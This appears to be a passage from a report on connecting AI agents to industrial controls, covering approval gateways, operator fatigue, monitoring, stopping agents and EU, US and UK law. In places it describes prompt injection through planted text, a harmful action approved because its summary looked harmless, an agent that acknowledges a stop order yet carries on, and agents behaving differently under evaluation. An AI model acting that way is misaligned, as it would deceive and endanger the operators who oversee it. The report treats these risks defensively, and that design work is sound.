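An approval, like a command that arrives late, can also become outdated. The gateway should tie each approval to one exact value, give it an expiry time, and repeat the safety checks before acting. If nobody answers the approval request, the setpoint should stay as it is.

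### What the operator needs to see

An operator who sees only the message "Level low, raise to 1.9 m?" can't tell whether the agent has misread the level. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight means little unless people can see what is happening without relying on the agent. They also cite evidence that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. The approval screen should therefore first show the level, flow and hatch readings straight from the plant, then the exact command as the gateway received it.

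The agent's explanation is the least reliable part of a request, because planted text can influence it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, where a reviewer approves a harmful action because its summary looks harmless.

Operators also lose skills they no longer use. Mitchell and colleagues recall the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills. At the tank, for example, operators could run it by hand for one shift a month.

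### How many proposals an operator can judge

Industrial plants have long had to limit how often they interrupt an operator. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191 set a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. About two every ten minutes is sub-optimal and is the most an operator can manage for long. More than that is poor.

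These limits were not made for agents' proposals, but judging a proposal takes similar work. If an operator already receives *a* alarms an hour, the room for proposals is roughly

*n* = 6 − *a*.

When there are four alarms an hour, the operator can judge two proposals an hour. An agent that proposed a change every minute would make 30 times that many.

Operators can handle even fewer alarms when the decisions are difficult. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* describes a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. The operator has to work out which flows are wrong, and may manage only a few such alarms in an hour. An average can also hide bursts of alarms. In Hollifield's example, a week with an acceptable average of 138 alarms a day included two bursts that together brought 252 alarms in 70 minutes. An agent would probably make more proposals during the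 disturbances that cause such bursts, so the gateway should hold back any that aren't urgent.

### What happens when people approve too much

The best measurements of human approval come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

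The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A trained operator who gets two requests an hour and looks after a real tank should do better, but nobody seems to have measured this.

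In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates how extra approval requests can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one until its reliability reaches 20%. When the reviewer had to judge all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the software passed on only the riskiest 64% of actions, that figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how real reviewers perform. Anthropic's testers also got worse over time, but they were far less reliable than Turan's simulated reviewer from the start.

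### Automatic, approved and forbidden commands

The owner can limit approval requests by sorting commands into three groups. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise sorting commands by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which ones need approval.

| Group | Examples | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | A setpoint change within all the gateway's rules; switching on a lamp | Small and easy to correct |
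| Approved | A change of more than 0.1 m in ten minutes, up to 2.0 m; a dose of disinfectant; unlocking a door | Large, irreversible or too fast to stop |
| Forbidden | Opening the inlet valve directly; changing the trip, the alarm limits or the agent's own permissions | Removes a protection |

Changes to the controller's program need stricter approval rules. The assistant in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) gives advice freely and shows code on request. It compiles the code only when an engineer starts the compilation, and loads it onto the PLC only after the engineer explicitly confirms.

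Owners should also test the people who approve the agent's actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests giving them proposals with deliberate errors, which the software blocks even if approved, and recording how long they take to decide and how often they refuse. If an operator approves a proposal to fill the tank while the hatch is open, the agent is in practice working without approval.

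### What to record

Each agent needs its own identity, separate from any user's, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's. For the tank, a complete record of one command could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Agent and responsible person | Tank agent 1, for the shift supervisor |
| Software | Model version, prompt version, list of tools |
| Inputs | Level 1.50 m at 14:00:00, and the operator's request for 10 cm more |
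| Command | Setpoint from 1.50 to 1.60 m |
| Decision | Gateway accepted it, no approval required |
| Measured effect | 200 litres through the flow meter, level 1.60 m at 14:02:10 |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have no write access to their logs, since a misled agent could otherwise delete evidence. They also warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. Saul (2025), who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, writes in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that the evidence companies often lack after an incident includes prompts, model versions and records of agents' decisions.

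### Comparing commands with the water

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems and an alert when an agent's actions don't match its stated intentions. At the tank, physical readings allow this comparison to be more precise.

| Mismatch | Possible cause |
| --- | --- |
| The agent reports a new setpoint, but the controller still has the old one | A failed or invented command |
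| The setpoint has changed, but the gateway has no record of a command | Someone bypassed the gateway |
| The setpoint has risen, but no water flows in | A stuck valve or an empty supply pipe |
| The level doesn't match the water that has flowed in and out | A false reading, a faulty meter or a leak |

For the last comparison, the monitor calculates

*e* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁) − (*V*_in − *V*_out) / *A*,

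where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the levels at the start and end of the period, *V*_in and *V*_out the volumes of water, and *A* the floor area. If everything worked perfectly, *e* would be zero. Suppose 1,000 litres flow in and 1,000 out in an hour, and each meter can be wrong by 1%. That could account for 20 litres, or 1 cm. If each level reading can be off by half a centimetre, another 1 cm is possible, so the alarm should sound when *e* exceeds 2 cm in either direction. A leak of less than 40 litres an hour might escape this check.

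None of these comparisons detects a misled agent that sends permitted commands, because its commands, records and readings all agree. A change in its behavior might reveal the problem, for instance if it usually makes three changes a day and suddenly makes 20. Each alert adds to the operator's six alarms an hour, so a monitor that raises many false alarms leaves the operator with less attention for approvals.

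### Stopping the agent without endangering the process

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely with a button, with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a fixed order because an abrupt stop can release heat or pressure. Perez adds that a halted agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other programs still carry out. For example, a script that the agent wrote last week can keep running after the agent stops.

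The tank's agent might lower the setpoint from 1.5 m to 1.0 m for an inspection. If someone stops the agent before it restores the setpoint, the controller keeps holding 1.0 m, which leaves less water for the fire sprinklers. Each task therefore needs a defined safe state. At the tank, this is a level of 1.5 m when the hatch is closed and a closed inlet valve when the hatch is open. The controller could return to 1.5 m by itself if the agent doesn't renew a temporary setpoint every hour, while the hatch interlock protects anyone inside.

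Different machines need different safe states. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot arm carrying a heavy load may have to put it down before it stops. A home's heating should return to its ordinary thermostat instead of switching off.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) likewise separates withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it, although a collision or excessive force should trigger the safety response immediately. If the controller can run the tank alone, stopping the agent is as safe as stopping the escalator, and anyone on the shift should be allowed to do it. Only a qualified operator should shut down the process.

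A well-behaved agent can cooperate when told to stop. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) counts an interruption as safe if the agent pauses, holds or cancels queued operations, saves its position and waits for clearance to resume. An agent that acknowledges the order but carries on fails the test. A compromised agent may do this, so the gateway must be able to block it without its cooperation. Waiting for the agent's token to expire would take too long. If the gateway checks a list of approved agents at every request, removing the agent from the list blocks its next command.

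People often lack the technical means to stop an AI system. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible in principle, the technical capacity was usually missing in incidents involving physical harm or agentic systems, and someone with the authority to stop the system was usually missing in the others.

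### If someone may have compromised the tank's agent

Saul warns that an improvised response can do more damage than the attacker, for instance when stopping an agent corrupts the work of other systems. The owner should therefore agree on the steps beforehand and practise them. For the tank, they could be:

1. Stop the plant-side program that collects the agent's proposals. Readings can continue to flow out.
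2. Check the level, the inlet valve and the hatch at the tank itself. If the water is rising unexpectedly or someone is inside, close the hand valve.
3. Return the controller to 1.5 m under ordinary automation, or run the tank by hand if the controller may also be compromised.
4. Revoke all the agent's keys and tokens, and cancel its scheduled tasks and scripts.
5. Copy the logs, prompts and the agent's memory before anyone restarts or deletes anything.
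6. Compare the controller's program and limits with a trusted copy, and find out how the attacker got in.
7. Restart the agent with new keys and read-only access, and restore its write access only after the cause is gone.

If two people are on duty, one can do the first step while the other goes to the tank. The fourth step requires a list of every key the agent holds, which Saul says companies often don't have.

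NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also recommends that organisations run drills, and that they verify containment before agents resume. It lists unauthorised use of physical actuators as a possible "control incident", but excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The tank's owner shouldn't copy that distinction into an emergency plan, because operators can't know at first whether someone has misled the agent, and the first steps are the same either way.

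### Testing before release

Each kind of test reveals different faults, so the agent should pass through several before it can change a real setpoint.

| Test | At the tank | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Months of varied water use in a few hours | Anything the model of the tank leaves out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real gateway and controller run a simulated tank | Worn valves and faulty wiring |
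| Injected faults and attacks | A frozen level reading, a lost reply, planted text in a log | Faults and attacks that nobody thought of |
| Read-only trial | The agent receives live readings, but its proposals go only to a log | How the agent reacts to the effects of its own commands |

A hardware-in-the-loop test is only useful if the hardware and simulator together behave like the plant. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) connected real PLCs to a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and synchronised the two so that the results would be the same whether a PLC or the simulator controlled a given function.

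Testers should keep some attacks secret from the developers. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automatic check for coding agents, it shared one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic improved the check, the share of attacks missed across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. In the withheld set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks the developers knew about.

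A read-only trial also needs to be long enough to detect rare harmful proposals. If the agent makes 300 proposals and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful proposals could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent proposals). At six proposals a day, reaching 300 takes 50 days. A new model version can behave differently, so the owner should repeat the tests after each change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which is a reason to keep monitoring them after release.

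### The 2026 guidance and the cost of caution

In guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In practice, this means increasing an agent's access and autonomy in stages. Each agent should have a separate network zone, short-lived credentials and permissions that shrink automatically if the agent misbehaves. Owners should be able to restore an earlier version of the agent.

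The guidance is about office IT and refers plant owners to the agencies' December 2025 principles. For a plant owner, reversibility also has to cover a command's physical effect, because restoring earlier software doesn't undo it. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderately risky actions. The extra approvals may add little if the agents use the same model, since a second call to the same model was the least convincing check in the simulated acetone plant.

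Requiring human approval for each setpoint change largely cancels the benefit of automation, because an operator who properly checks a proposal for 1.6 m has done most of the work of choosing it. The operator can instead approve a plan, such as keeping the level between 1.4 and 1.7 m for the coming week, and let the gateway enforce it. People also seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of single requests, although plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

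A misled agent can do anything within the range that an approved plan permits, so the whole range has to be harmless. Requiring individual approval for rare, irreversible actions causes little delay. An agent that asks twice a day and waits ten minutes each time loses 20 minutes a day, during which the controller keeps the tank at its old level. Anthropic now lets its automatic check replace most approvals, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

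## What the law requires of connected machines and their makers

Most of the advice on approvals, gateways and network zones is voluntary. Binding law covers agents indirectly, through duties on companies that make machines, sell connected products or run essential services. The EU has the most detailed rules, but many don't apply yet.

| EU law | Who has the duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
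| NIS2 Directive | Larger operators in listed sectors | National laws, due by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of connected products | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines, and anyone who substantially modifies one | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Providers and users of the AI system | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | Mainly makers of connected products | 11 December 2027 |
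| AI requirements for machinery | Makers of machines | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

### Protection against corruption

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), sets health and safety requirements for machines sold or first used in the EU. It covers industrial robots and production lines but excludes most household appliances, including robot vacuums.

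A new rule in the updated machinery regulation covers "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate changes to a machine's software or data. It also requires makers to ensure that connecting another device, on site or remotely, doesn't create a hazardous situation. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* notes that the rules cover employees who make changes without malicious intent as well as hackers. An AI agent that sends a permitted but dangerous setpoint doesn't corrupt anything, though the requirement about connected devices might still apply.

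Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks that could cause a hazard. They must also log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. If a control system has "self-evolving behaviour", it must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

The European Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to these requirements. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed the chapter on corruption on 5 November 2026, less than three months before the Regulation applies.

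### Safety functions that learn

The makers of most machines can assess their own products and declare them compliant. The Regulation removes this option for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body (an independent assessor approved for the task) must be involved in assessing these functions. It assesses only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

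The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A safety system that keeps learning while the machine runs clearly qualifies. A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify, especially if it has a memory that changes how it acts. IBF Solutions reports that in October the guide's editorial group had still not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions.

An agent that only chooses setpoints performs no safety function, but the software that limits those setpoints might. The Next Web argues that a Model Hardware Standard file that limits a robot arm's speed may be a regulated safety component. The Regulation allows software to be a safety component, so the file could well be one if a vendor supplies it separately to protect people near the arm, but probably isn't if the limit only protects the motor. A fixed limit doesn't learn, so it wouldn't need assessment by a notified body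 under the rule for learning systems.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act sets its main safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI safety components. It would originally have applied these requirements directly to machinery, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs, human oversight, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents.

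The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for other systems. The rules for uses listed in the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a water utility's tank could fall under the AI Act even though machinery has moved. It is unclear whether the tank's agent is a safety component. The omnibus's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, which describes an agent that chooses water levels. But the legal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which might cover an agent that lets the tank run too low for the sprinklers.

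### Reporting exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a data connection, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They file these reports through a platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs and describes in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. ITCKO's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. For an exploited flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

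The reporting duty also applies to old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers only have to report what they know about, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that they don't have to search their old products for flaws. A factory that discovers an attack should therefore tell the manufacturer.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also design products to be secure, protect them against unauthorised access and fix flaws throughout a stated support period. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. The Commission's July 2026 guidance is more than 80 pages long but isn't binding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

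### Duties of the operator

The NIS2 Directive applies to the organisations that use the equipment, generally medium-sized and large operators in sectors such as energy, drinking water, chemicals, food and some kinds of manufacturing. They must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and senior management must approve the measures. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

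NIS2 has no special rules for agents, but an operator can hardly assess its risks properly without including an agent that can change setpoints. Each member state writes its own law to implement NIS2, so the details vary.

### An agent added to a certified robot

Suppose that in March 2027 a factory buys a new robot that stacks boxes inside a fence. A safety controller stops the arm when someone opens the gate. The manufacturer certified the robot without an AI agent. In March 2028, the factory adds an agent from another company.

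Under the Machinery Regulation, this is a substantial modification only if all of these conditions hold:

- The change is physical or digital and happens after the robot's sale or first use.
- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The factory therefore needs a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

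The result depends on what the agent can do.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
| --- | --- |
| The agent chooses the order of the boxes | No, because it creates no new hazard |
| It chooses speeds within the range that the manufacturer allows for outside control | Probably not, because the manufacturer planned for such commands |
| It can exceed the certified speed, so the factory adds a light curtain and changes the safety controller | Yes |
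| It could send excessive speeds, but a new gateway blocks them and the safety controller stays the same | Unclear |

In the second row, the manufacturer may have expected commands from an ordinary production program, not from a language model. The Regulation doesn't specify how precisely the manufacturer must have foreseen the change. In the last row, the gateway may count as a protective device, but it requires no change to the safety control system, so the last condition, read literally, isn't met, even if the agent has made the robot more dangerous. The Commission's guide is meant to cover substantial modification, but that chapter isn't out yet.

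A strong independent safety system therefore has a legal advantage too. If the fence and gate switch protect everyone whatever the agent does, the factory needs no new protective device. As an employer, it still has a separate duty to keep the robot safe for its workers.

### Who becomes the manufacturer

Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected machine. If the factory's own engineers made the change, the factory would have to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents, declare that the robot complies and affix the CE marking. If the factory hired a contractor, the contractor would probably take on these obligations under the law's wording, but the contract should specify who prepares the documents. The company that sold the agent doesn't become the robot's manufacturer just by supplying software.

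A private person who modifies a machine for personal use doesn't legally become its manufacturer. This exemption covers someone who connects an agent to a motorised garage door at home, even if the change makes the door more dangerous.

The factory could also become a manufacturer without modifying any machine. EU law defines machinery to include several machines arranged and controlled "so that they function as an integral whole". If the agent coordinates the robot with a conveyor and a wrapping machine, the three may count as a new machine. It is unclear from the definition whether coordination by an agent is enough when each machine can still run alone.

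Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, a modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or changes its intended purpose. A new remote connection could meet this test without creating any hazard that needs a new guard. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, whoever makes or commissions such a change becomes the manufacturer. However, the Act refers to someone who modifies a product and then makes it available on the market, so a factory that keeps the robot for its own use would probably not count as the manufacturer.

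### Who reports the flaw

If an attacker exploits a flaw and takes control of the robot, who has to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on where the flaw is.

| Location of the flaw | Who reports |
| --- | --- |
| The robot's own software | The robot's manufacturer |
| A program that the agent's vendor supplies to connect the agent to the robot | The vendor |
| A cloud service that the vendor designed for this program and that the program needs | The vendor, because the service counts as part of the product |
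| A connecting program that the factory wrote for itself | Nobody, because it was never on the market |
| A general cloud model that the factory only accesses remotely | Probably nobody |

The third row follows the rule in TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* that a product includes remote data processing if its maker is responsible for that processing and the product needs it for one of its functions. The last row follows the Commission's final guidance, which excludes software that runs remotely and that users merely access, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If a factory writes its own connection to a general cloud model, an attacker could therefore exploit either the connection or the model without anyone having to report it under this Act. The factory must still report the incident if it is significant and NIS2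 covers the factory.

The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions, which prompt injection exploits, seems to fit that definition, but no update removes it completely. If every successful injection had to be reported, vendors might have to send many reports about a flaw that is already well known.

### The dispute over overlapping duties

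Before the omnibus, the maker of a machine with an AI safety component faced assessment under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry lobby group DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the end of this double assessment, which it estimates will save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP likewise expects that manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

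Trade unionists are less satisfied. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. They argue that the omnibus leaves workers' protection uncertain until August 2028. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

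EU lawmakers answer that the new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The deadline is also the same as for AI in other regulated products, so if the Commission meets it, the requirements for machinery will come no later than those for other products. The unions' concern is stronger if the Commission is late, because machinery can no longer fall back on the AI Act's own requirements. The forklift's maker will still face some rules before 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires learning safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A braking system with a fixed model may not be covered, which again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving".

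Lawmakers have also tried to reduce the overlap between machine safety and cybersecurity rules. A machine with a certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme will count as meeting the safety rules on protection against corruption and on control systems, as far as the certificate covers them. A manufacturer can also make one declaration for several EU laws. The same attack can still require two reports, one from the vendor under the Cyber Resilience Act and another from the factory under NIS2.

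### The United States

The US has no general federal law on the cybersecurity of industrial machines. Its binding rules apply to particular sectors:

- **Electricity:** Operators of the high-voltage grid must follow mandatory cybersecurity standards known as NERC CIP, which cover matters such as remote access and changes to important systems.
- **Pipelines:** The Transportation Security Administration requires the operators of critical pipelines to separate their industrial networks from office networks and to report incidents.
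- **Drinking water:** Utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their systems, including electronic and automated ones, every five years. This law doesn't prescribe particular protections.
- **Hazardous chemicals:** Workplace safety rules require plants with large amounts of certain chemicals to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them.

The chemical rule may be the most useful for agents, although it predates them. It requires a plant to consider how a change would affect safety before making it, whereas the EU's test for substantial modification mainly decides who has the manufacturer's duties. A plant would probably have to assess the safety effects before letting an agent adjust a reactor.

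Congress also passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement takes effect only after CISA issues a final rule. NIST's guide to operational technology and CISA's principles on AI are voluntary, though a court could consider them when deciding whether an operator took reasonable care. California requires consumer devices to have reasonable security features, while the federal Cyber Trust Mark for these devices is a voluntary label.

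### The UK's rules for home devices

The UK has regulated consumer connected products since 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. Manufacturers may not give all their devices the same default password. They must publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long the product will receive security updates. Serious breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

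Northern Ireland also applies many EU rules on goods, so its Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) examines the Digital Omnibus.

The UK's three product requirements address basic weaknesses and don't cover how a device handles commands. A smart lock can comply and still open whenever a misled agent with valid access sends the command. The rules also wouldn't have prevented the DJI Romo leak, which didn't involve passwords.
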